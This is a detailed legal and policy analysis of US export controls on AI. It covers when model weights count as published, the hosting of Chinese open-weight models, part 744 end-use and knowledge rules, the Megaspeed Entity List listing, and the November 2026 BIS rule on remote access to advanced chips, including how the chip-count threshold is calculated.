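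Many developers set conditions on downloading a model's weights. If anyone can get the weights by giving a name and accepting a license, and may then pass them on, they are probably still published. A license that forbids certain uses probably doesn't change this, because section 734.7 concerns whether people can share the weights. The weights are not published if the developer approves applicants one by one or forbids redistribution, and probably not if it blocks downloads from China. Perversely, a cautious developer that screens its users keeps its model subject to the EAR and its license requirements, which it could avoid by screening nobody.

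A private fine-tune is a new set of weights. Suppose a bank in New York downloads an open model, trains it further on its own records and keeps the result. The original is still published, but the bank's version is not, and sending it to the Singapore office is an export of an EAR99 item. That normally needs no license. Under 4E091 the answer could have been different for a very large model. BIS exempted derivatives of published models unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training total, whichever was higher. (The preamble gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, which would have been an awkward discrepancy had anyone needed to comply.)

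Last, a developer may keep the weights private and sell access to a hosted model to anyone with a credit card. The public can then get the model's answers but not its weights.

### Whether public access took Fable 5 outside the EAR

The Harvard Law Review essay nevertheless suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out", because the section excludes widely disseminated software. Fable 5 had many users before the June order, and if that counted as publication, Commerce had no jurisdiction over the model.

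The argument does not fit the wording of the section well, because wide use alone does not make software published. A retail program may sell millions of copies and still be unpublished if its license forbids buyers to copy it for others. The EAR also have a separate license exception for mass-market software, which would have little purpose if popularity were enough to count as publication. Fable's users received no copy at all, so unlike retail buyers they had nothing to disseminate.

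The AI Diffusion Rule supports the same conclusion. In it, BIS defined a closed-weight model as one whose weights are not published, and assumed throughout that the public would use such models through apps and APIs. BIS evidently did not think that an open API amounted to publication.

Anthropic could make better use of section 734.7 as a reply to Commerce. If each chat hands the model over to a foreign user, then a company that offers chats to everyone has arguably made the model available to the public. Commerce would have to answer that customers can't pass the model on, which comes close to conceding that they never received it. But this is the argument that access is not a release, which Anthropic could make without mentioning publication. A user can post an individual answer online for anyone to copy, but that publishes only the answer's text, not the model.

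### Whether BIS could narrow the exclusion

The exclusion for published material is in BIS's own regulations, and BIS has narrowed it before. Since 2020, certain files for making firearms on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool have stayed subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS could try to do the same for model weights without new legislation, though it would face the objection that publishing code is protected speech.

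In January 2025 BIS decided against controlling open weights "for now". It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also valued what small companies and safety researchers do with open models. The facts about capability have since changed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July assessment by British and American government institutes of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. On a test of writing exploits for 41 recent browser-engine flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, while the most capable closed models averaged about twenty. Two months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, another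 Chinese company, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months before that report, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release.

This is a reason to worry more about open weights, but it doesn't strengthen the case for an American export control on them. BIS can deter a company in California from publishing, but it has no comparable power over Moonshot or Zhipu. Stronger foreign open-weight models would also have narrowed 4E091, because the entry exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, wherever that model came from.

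### Chinese open-weight models on American servers

The most capable open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, and many American companies rent access to them from American providers. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post).

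Export controls do little to stop US providers from hosting Chinese models. A provider that downloads Qwen in Oregon and serves customers in Ohio exports nothing. The Entity List doesn't help much either, because it only restricts what others may send to a listed company. Zhipu is on the list, and anyone can still download its weights for free. A US host would need a license to send Zhipu a privately improved version of the model, or unpublished technical advice about it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American goods, but American companies could have kept hosting its models.

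General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, buy, store, use, finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. In May 2025 BIS warned companies everywhere that advanced Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, had probably been made in breach of US rules (Lichtenbaum, 2025, *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*). A provider that runs Qwen on Ascend chips therefore takes a serious risk because of the chips rather than the model.

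BIS could not make the same argument about published weights, even if a Chinese company trained the model on smuggled Nvidia GPUs, because the prohibition covers only items subject to the EAR and published weights are not. If the company supplied a private version to an American cloud, that file would be subject to the EAR once it was on a US server, as is any unpublished software or technology in the country. BIS would still have to show that a violation involving the chips was a violation "in connection with" the weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made that link easier to argue for very large unpublished models, through its provision covering weights made abroad on controlled chips. That provision covered only 4E091 models, so it no longer applies to anything.

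Import restrictions are a better fit for a Chinese model on an American server. Executive Order 13873, from 2019, declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information and communications technology and services (ICTS). Under Commerce's ICTS rules, it can prohibit transactions in technology designed or supplied by companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, including China, if it finds an undue or unacceptable risk. In 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the order a bad basis for restricting Fable because it was designed for imports, which is also why it suits a Chinese model. Commerce would still need to identify a transaction in which a foreign party has an interest, and that may be difficult when a provider has only downloaded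 a free file. The order also rests on IEEPA, which exempts informational materials.

Commerce had not used the ICTS power this way by late November 2026. Reuters reported on November 18 that officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, but were discussing whether to require American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese developers if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

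The restrictions that exist, or are closest to existing, concern government purchasing. Washington banned DeepSeek from government agencies in October, and experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) thought the ban might also influence cloud providers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that would go further. H.R. 10670, a House bill, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense authorization bill would bar the Defense Department from models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging, so a fine-tuned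 version of Alibaba's Qwen would still be barred under a new name.

As of late 2026, an American provider can host published Chinese weights for commercial customers without a license from BIS. It may have to keep those models, and anything built on them, out of any products it sells to the federal government.

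## When a provider is liable for what its customers do

A compute provider can usually rent out machines, and a developer can send unlisted model weights to most countries, without an export license. But either may need one because of who the customer is or what the customer is doing. These end-use and end-user controls are in part 744 of the EAR, and most of them depend on what the provider knows.

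### Prohibited uses and users

According to BIS's overview of part 744, several of its sections forbid anyone to export, reexport or transfer items for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities without a license.

Section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, does the same for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. It covers any item subject to the EAR that the exporter knows is intended, "entirely or in part", for a military-intelligence end use or end user. An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. For China, BIS names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, but other such organizations also count. "End use" means developing, producing, operating or maintaining weapons and other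 military items that support one of these organizations. Supplying a military-intelligence bureau that uses a language model to translate foreign newspapers requires a license because the bureau is an end user, even though the translation is not a military-intelligence end use. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial.

Section 744.21, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers ordinary military customers. For China, it restricts only the items on a particular list. The stricter section doesn't apply to a Chinese army repair depot, for example, because the depot is not an intelligence organization.

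All of these sections restrict the movement of items, so they do not normally apply to a provider that rents out a computer but keeps possession of it.

### Why a listed company can still rent computers

The Entity List has the same limitation. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), suppliers now need a license to provide Megaspeed with any item subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

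If BIS lists a Chinese laboratory, an American cloud company can't ship it a server or send it unpublished weights. But the listing alone doesn't stop the company from letting the laboratory use a server in Virginia, because computing time is not an "item" under the export rules. Any unpublished software or manual that the company sends along with the service still requires a license.

The law is less certain when the machines are abroad. An in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end user, so BIS could argue that a Malaysian data center makes a transfer whenever it rents GPUs to a new customer. If that were right, Chinese companies' rentals would already have needed licenses under the existing controls on supplying advanced chips to D:5 companies, and BIS would have had much less reason to write section 744.24, the November 2026 rule on data centers. But Morrison Foerster notes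 that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that D:5 companies used remotely, so providers can't assume BIS agrees that earlier rentals needed no license.

Some chip licenses also require buyers to prevent listed companies from renting their machines. Under BIS's January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users, including parties that part 744 prohibits.

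A listed company might try to buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, but then suspended the change until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has prolonged the suspension, a supplier now has to check who owns a customer as well as whether the customer is listed.

### Support by US persons

Section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR), can apply to a service even if no item moves. It forbids a US person to "support" certain activities without a license. Support includes "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" them. Renting out GPUs, configuring them for a customer, and financing their purchase are all services.

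The term "US person" covers everyone who is not a foreign person, wherever they are, and also anyone physically in the United States. A subsidiary formed under Malaysian law is not a US person, even if an American company owns all of it, but its American employees are US persons.

A US person may not support certain weapons of mass destruction programs, plants that make chemical weapons precursors, or military intelligence. The countries covered depend on the activity. The ban on supporting chemical weapons work applies worldwide, while the military-intelligence ban covers China, Russia and a few other countries. BIS added that ban in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) to carry out a provision of ECRA on foreign military intelligence services.

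The list does not include ordinary military work. Congress later gave BIS authority over US persons' activities relating to specific foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed to use that authority to cover support for military end users, military production and intelligence agencies. The regulation still did not include these additions in August 2026. BIS could adopt them without further action by Congress, and a cloud contract with a foreign army's supplier might then need a license even if the work was unrelated to intelligence.

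In comments on BIS's October 2023 chip rule, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, said BIS would have to use existing and new US-person controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. CSET advised against doing so, partly because the customers could move to foreign providers and the United States would see less of what they were building. This is a weakness of US-person controls, because they don't cover a Singaporean provider with no American staff, whereas a control attached to US-made chips does.

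### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a provider has knowledge of a circumstance if it is actually aware of it or is aware of a high probability that it exists or will occur. BIS can infer awareness of a high probability if the provider consciously disregarded facts it knew or willfully avoided learning the facts.

A provider has actual knowledge if a customer tells its account manager that it is training a model ordered by Chinese military intelligence. If the customer says nothing but support engineers keep finding files that bear the intelligence bureau's name, the provider is probably aware of a high probability that the model is for the bureau. Telling the engineers to stop opening those files, which BIS calls self-blinding, would make the provider's position worse.

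In principle, a provider that honestly fails to notice something does not have knowledge of it. But the definition of knowledge includes "reason to know," so BIS has some room to argue that a careless provider should have understood what it saw.

Much of the evidence in such a case would be red flags. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added eleven red flags for sellers of advanced chips. They include a buyer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, a data center that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers it ordered, and a compute provider that can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more.

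A seller can go ahead with a sale if a red flag turns out to have an innocent explanation, but if the seller never asks, BIS can cite that failure as willful avoidance. Most of these red flags, however, suggest only that chips may reach Chinese companies. BIS would need more evidence to show that a seller who ignored one was avoiding knowledge of a weapons program or an intelligence agency.

### The policy statement of May 13, 2025

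On the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on how part 744 applies to training AI models. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) describes three activities that may require a license. For each, the license requirement depends on knowledge about the training and knowledge that the model will serve a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence end use or end user.

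A chip seller or distributor may need a license to send advanced chips to a provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train models for D:5 companies. It has to know about both the training and the model's eventual use, so knowing that a Malaysian data center has Chinese customers is not enough.

**Changing the use of chips already delivered.** A provider that already has the chips may need a license for an in-country transfer if it knows that "the transferee" will use them to train models for D:5 companies. A data center that hands its servers to another operator clearly makes a transfer. It is uncertain, as it is under the Entity List, whether a provider that keeps the servers and signs a new customer also makes one, although BIS's word "transferee" suggests that somebody has to receive the chips.

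**Supporting the training.** A US person may need a license to provide any service they know will be used for, or may assist, training for D:5 companies. This covers the most people, from a cloud company renting out GPUs in Ohio to an American contractor debugging a training run in Johor. Without the shared condition about the model's end use, it would cover American help with almost any training by a Chinese company, including training a model to recommend recipes.

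BIS wrote in its policy statement that the activities may trigger the existing controls in part 744, and such a statement doesn't have the force of a regulation. National Law Review's *BIS Issues Four Key Updates on Advanced Computing and AI Export Controls* (2025) nevertheless says that it informed the public of "new end-use controls". BIS does read section 744.22 broadly. That section concerns items intended for a military-intelligence end user, and BIS treats the chips as intended for whoever will use the model, even though that user would never receive the GPUs that trained it. A provider could dispute this reading, but it would have less to dispute under section 744.6, which requires only that a service may assist the end user.

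BIS called the statement an "update to previous advisory opinions" but did not name or withdraw those opinions. The weapons warning in the 2009 opinion covered only direct assistance. The statement adds military intelligence, which BIS did not control in 2009, and uses the much looser wording "may assist". It does not change the opinion's main conclusion, that supplying computing capacity is not an export. In November 2026 the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, still treated that conclusion as BIS's position until the new data center rule.

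The statement covers only training. It does not cover a provider that lets Chinese military intelligence run a finished model on its GPUs, but a US person who knowingly provides that service still violates section 744.6.

### A Chinese customer in a Malaysian data center

Suppose an American company owns a provider that was formed under Malaysian law and operates US-made GPUs near Kuala Lumpur. A software company from Hangzhou rents some of the GPUs to train a general-purpose language model. The software company also has a contract with the Chinese armed forces.

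The customer's nationality does not create liability under the controls described here, and neither does the training. (Section 744.24 separately requires a license if the volume of computing power is large enough.)

Whether a provider can serve a military supplier depends in large part on what the supplier's contract covers. If the customer writes software that schedules truck repairs for the army, the provider can keep renting it computing time, because section 744.6 does not cover ordinary military work and section 744.21 restricts items rather than services.

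If the contract is with the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, the customer is working for a military-intelligence end user, but the rental may be unrelated to that work. For example, the customer might supply the bureau with an old payroll program while training the model for retail banks. BIS could argue that anything that helps the bureau's supplier also benefits the bureau, but that argument would also cover any business that serves the supplier, including its landlord.

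The provider is liable if it knows that the bureau will use the model. If the customer says that the bureau will use it to sort intercepted messages, the training run assists a military-intelligence end user. The provider can't defend itself by showing that millions of civilians will use the same model to write emails, because section 744.22 covers an item intended only "in part" for the bureau. Failing to ask is no defense either if the customer's files made it fairly obvious that the bureau would use the model.

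Section 744.6 then applies to the American parent if its staff negotiate the contract or run the service, and to any American engineer in Malaysia who works on the cluster. The section exempts most Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries from its chipmaking controls, but not from its military-intelligence control. The Malaysian company is not a US person, but its GPUs are subject to the EAR. If this work changes the GPUs' end use, the company needs a license for an in-country transfer, despite its American ownership.

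If the provider learns about the bureau only halfway through the training run, its earlier work did not violate section 744.6, because it lacked the necessary knowledge. Any US person involved would need a license to continue.

### Megaspeed

BIS does not appear to have fined a compute provider for any of the three activities in the policy statement, but it has other ways to act against a foreign provider. It warned in the statement that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training such models even if they had not violated the EAR. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a notice to clients from the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, also points out this risk.

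BIS has to establish much less to list a company than to fine it, as the Megaspeed listing shows. BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny points out, BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred, and it did not have to prove what Megaspeed knew about its customers. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips, which is a different allegation from helping military intelligence.

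Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The listing doesn't forbid renting GPUs from Megaspeed. But an American customer that uploads unpublished software or model weights to Megaspeed's servers is sending items to a listed company and probably needs a license.

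## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a data center near Kuala Lumpur could rent thousands of US-designed GPUs to a Chinese company without a license, as long as it knew of no weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS ended this for large rentals with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects public comments, which in this case are due by January 19, 2027.

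The main addition is section 744.24 of the EAR, an end-use control on advanced chips. BIS also required licenses for sending such chips to five more countries, tightened its rules for chip factories and removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies began renting advanced chips soon after the United States stopped selling them to China. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. Much of this renting happens in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies dominate the market for rented computing power, according to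 *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

Before November, restrictions on a Chinese company's access to advanced chips depended largely on who owned the data center. Since November 17, 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send these chips to D:5 companies, even those located in other countries. In an earlier version of that control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the requirement to another section, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. A Chinese cloud company therefore needed a licensed supplier to equip its own data center in Malaysia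 with Nvidia chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that in August officials were already considering limits on such rentals. In November, BIS put the Singapore company Megaspeed on the Entity List. Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Commerce asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected its sites and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who used to lead it. Singapore has also investigated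 whether someone made false declarations about servers that went through the city to Malaysia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* reported his reinstatement on November 23. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting late against Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule was under discussion in August, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that finishing the rule could help the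 department answer its critics.

The BIS press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

Section 744.24 restricts the rental side of Megaspeed's reported business, which did not require moving chips into China. It adds little against a company willing to move controlled chips there without a license, which was already illegal.

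### Why the license attaches to the chips

Under section 744.24, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips within a foreign country if it knows that they will go into a data center that gives D:5 companies a significant volume of computing power. BIS did not declare that renting out a GPU is an export, which left the older advisory opinions on cloud computing formally in place. Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position without entirely upending it.

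Several companies in a supply chain may therefore need a license for the same chips. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells Nvidia GPUs to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a data center in Norway whose largest customer is in Beijing. The server maker and the distributor each need a license if they know about that customer at the time of their own sale. As elsewhere in part 744, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

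The control covers the chips in ECCN 3A090, the computers in 4A090, certain other products that contain such chips, and the associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own entry within 3A090. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but they remain subject to the EAR because BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that derive from US technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of that claim when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

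BIS also removed an exemption under the de minimis rule, which normally leaves a foreign-made product outside the EAR if it has little controlled US content. A company might have used the exemption for a large foreign-built system with relatively few US-origin chips. Under section 744.24, a company that knows of the prohibited use has to look through the finished product to the US chips inside it.

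BIS will review license applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so large rentals to Chinese companies can continue if BIS approves them.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

Computing power counts as "significant" above 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). BIS already used TPP to decide which chips are advanced enough to control. The notes to ECCN 3A090 define it for a single chip as

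TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can theoretically perform each second. Bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds already include this doubling, so the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, only needs to be multiplied by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

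Nvidia's H100, in its usual server version, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 chips exceed it. Nvidia's brochures often give a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data (sparsity). BIS does not count that gain, so a provider that used the brochure figure would calculate a limit of half the correct number of chips.

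| Chip | Peak speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Blackwell B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell in a GB200 rack | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 301 |
| Blackwell Ultra in a GB300 rack | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

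Nvidia sells the rack versions in cabinets of 72 chips, so five GB200 cabinets or three GB300 cabinets are enough. The GB300's TPP is so high because the chip is especially fast with 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running models. Its lead over the GB200 in training is smaller than its lead in TPP.

This is a small cluster by industry standards. Ninety-five standard servers hold 760 H100s and draw about one megawatt before cooling, while BIS's 2025 guidance to chip sellers recommended extra scrutiny starting at ten megawatts. The cluster is also far too small to train a frontier model from scratch. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and would need more than ten years to complete the 10^26 operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used as its threshold for listing a model's weights.

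TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. If BIS applies the number literally, a Chinese company would exceed the limit by renting 800 H100s for an afternoon but not by renting 700 all year.

### What counts toward the threshold

Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to the access that D:5 companies receive, not to the size of the data center. On this reading, an operator with 50,000 GPUs that rents 100 H100s to a firm in Shenzhen needs no license under section 744.24. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Almost all of them are large enough, but many may have few Chinese customers.

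The calculation is harder if customers share a pool of machines. A Chinese customer's jobs might use only 100 GPUs at a time but could run on any of 10,000, and BIS could say that the customer has access to all 10,000. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve D:5 companies from those that serve everyone else.

It is unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to different Chinese customers. If five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s from the same data center, each has access to about 3.2 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they have 15.8 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the control in the rule's background section as covering access for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country, which suggests a separate calculation for each customer. But BIS refers to "companies"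 in its summary of the rule. Law firms' descriptions differ in the same way, with Wiley writing of computing power for "an entity" and Morrison Foerster of access for "customers". The word "aggregate" in the threshold may only mean that the chips are added up, so it doesn't settle the question. It is safer for a provider to add the customers together as well, since the rule's purpose is to limit what Chinese companies as a group can rent.

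Operators must count linked data centers together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator can't avoid the rule by putting 400 of a customer's H100s in Johor and 400 in Batam if the two sites work as one system. But the test doesn't combine the sites of unrelated operators, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and links between distant sites are slow. Running a finished model this way would be much easier, since separate clusters can answer different users.

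### Which customers count

The rule treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, the same test that BIS has applied to chip sales since 2023. The Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker is therefore probably covered, because its own head office is in China. A French company in which a Chinese investor holds 10 percent is not covered, because the investor is not its parent.

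BIS nevertheless expects chip exporters, foundries and data centers to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A provider would have to ask about the 10 percent holding even though it should not by itself create a license requirement.

The control also covers indirect access. If a data center leases 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Dubai, and the reseller rents them all to a company in Hangzhou, the data center needs a license for any new chips it knows will serve that arrangement. It is less clear whether a hosted model gives its users access to computing power. A person in Beijing who sends a few prompts uses far less than 12 million TPP. A Chinese company that bought enough API calls to keep 800 H100s busy might use that much, and BIS could argue that the phrase "direct or indirect access" covers it. But the company would get only the model's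 answers and could not use the machines for anything else. BIS wrote the rule with rented chips in mind, and applying it to API customers would be a much larger change than anything it announced.

### Data centers inside the United States

BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary of the rule but uses "wherever located" in its description of section 744.24. A reader could take the second phrase to include data centers in the United States, such as those in Virginia.

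The acts that need a license are exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which all end in a foreign country. A sale of GPUs by Nvidia to a data center in Virginia is none of these, and neither is a shipment from a factory in Taiwan to Virginia. A company in Shanghai can therefore still rent 10,000 GPUs in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, though the older end-use controls and sanctions still apply. "Wherever located" most likely means that the rule covers data centers in Norway or Japan as well as those in Malaysia.

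Chips at an American site might count toward the threshold if the site is linked to a foreign one. Suppose a provider runs a single system across Oregon and Singapore, and a Chinese customer uses 500 H100s at each site. If the chips in Oregon count, the total is over the threshold and the provider needs a license to send more chips to Singapore for this service. BIS's general descriptions of the rule don't resolve this case.

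It is odd that a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips leaves out data centers in the United States, which has the largest concentration of those chips. For some Chinese companies, the easiest lawful way around section 744.24 may be to move their work to an American cloud. BIS probably had little choice, because to license the rental of chips in the United States it would need the power to license remote access itself, which the Remote Access Security Act would give it.

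### Running models, and the exclusion for recommender systems

BIS says in the summary that it wants to limit D:5 companies' ability to train advanced models, but the background section refers to "training or running" such models and lists risks such as cyber-espionage and disinformation, which come largely from models already in use. The threshold measures the hardware a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it, so inference, the running of a finished model, appears to count the same as training. BIS's May 2025 policy statement covered only training.

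The rule's one exclusion supports this reading. Section 744.24 does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. Much of a recommender system's work is inference, so much of the exclusion would be unnecessary if inference didn't count.

A Chinese retailer can therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Bangkok to recommend shoes to its customers, but its supplier would need a license if the retailer used the same machines for a chatbot. BIS reasons that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. However, the same chips can do both, so a customer could run recommendations during the day and train a language model at night. Many compute providers have preferred not to know what their customers are running, but a provider that relies on the exclusion has to know. It will also be hard to classify a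 shopping assistant that recommends products through a general-purpose language model.

### Chips already in place

A data center may lawfully buy GPUs for local customers and then sign a large Chinese client a year later. Under the rule, whoever makes that transfer, whether the data center's owner, its operator or someone else, needs a license for the change, even if they took no part in the original sale.

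Here the rule comes close to regulating the rental itself. The chips don't move and the operator keeps possession of them, but their end use changes, and BIS treats that change as an in-country transfer. Before November, it was uncertain whether an operator made a transfer by taking on a new customer. BIS has now decided that it does for rentals above the threshold, though a provider could still dispute this in court.

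BIS says data centers that were already giving D:5 companies this much computing power before the rule came out must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 (90 days after November 19), or "face future export restrictions". Under this wording, applying by then would not be enough.

The threat is less direct than the usual penalties for an export violation, probably because BIS had nothing else to tie the requirement to. An operator that continues an existing service does not ship a chip or change its use, so it is hard to identify an export, reexport or transfer that would need a license. BIS can still deny that operator more chips or put it on the Entity List, which may be a sufficient threat to a company that must replace its hardware every few years.

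Companies with covered chips already on their way when the rule took effect got a separate allowance of 30 days, subject to conditions.

The rule is more contentious where BIS discusses the legal status of older deployments that D:5 companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable" and warns of enforcement risk. Operators have good arguments that the earlier rentals were lawful. Wiley writes that before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the hardware itself would need a license. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise complied with the EAR that, until further notice, its May 2026 guidance did not require them to stop using their chips.

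BIS could argue that the older license requirement already applies in some cases, because it covers chips that are "for" a D:5 company. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 GPUs to fill a hall that a Chinese company had already leased in full, BIS could say that the chips were for the Chinese company all along. General Prohibition 10 could then forbid anyone who knew of such a violation to service or resell the chips. But BIS describes section 744.24 as a "logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover chips for rent.

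### Five more countries

Separately from section 744.24, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This requirement depends on the destination, not on the data center's customers. A supplier would need a license to send a few H100 servers to a Malaysian hospital for its own research, even if no Chinese company will use them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

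The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there, as long as the supplier reports the transactions. An American cloud company can keep equipping its Malaysian data center without waiting for the license that a Malaysian competitor would need. The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement. Section 744.24 still applies if the American company's Malaysian data center rents 800 H100s to a Chinese customer.

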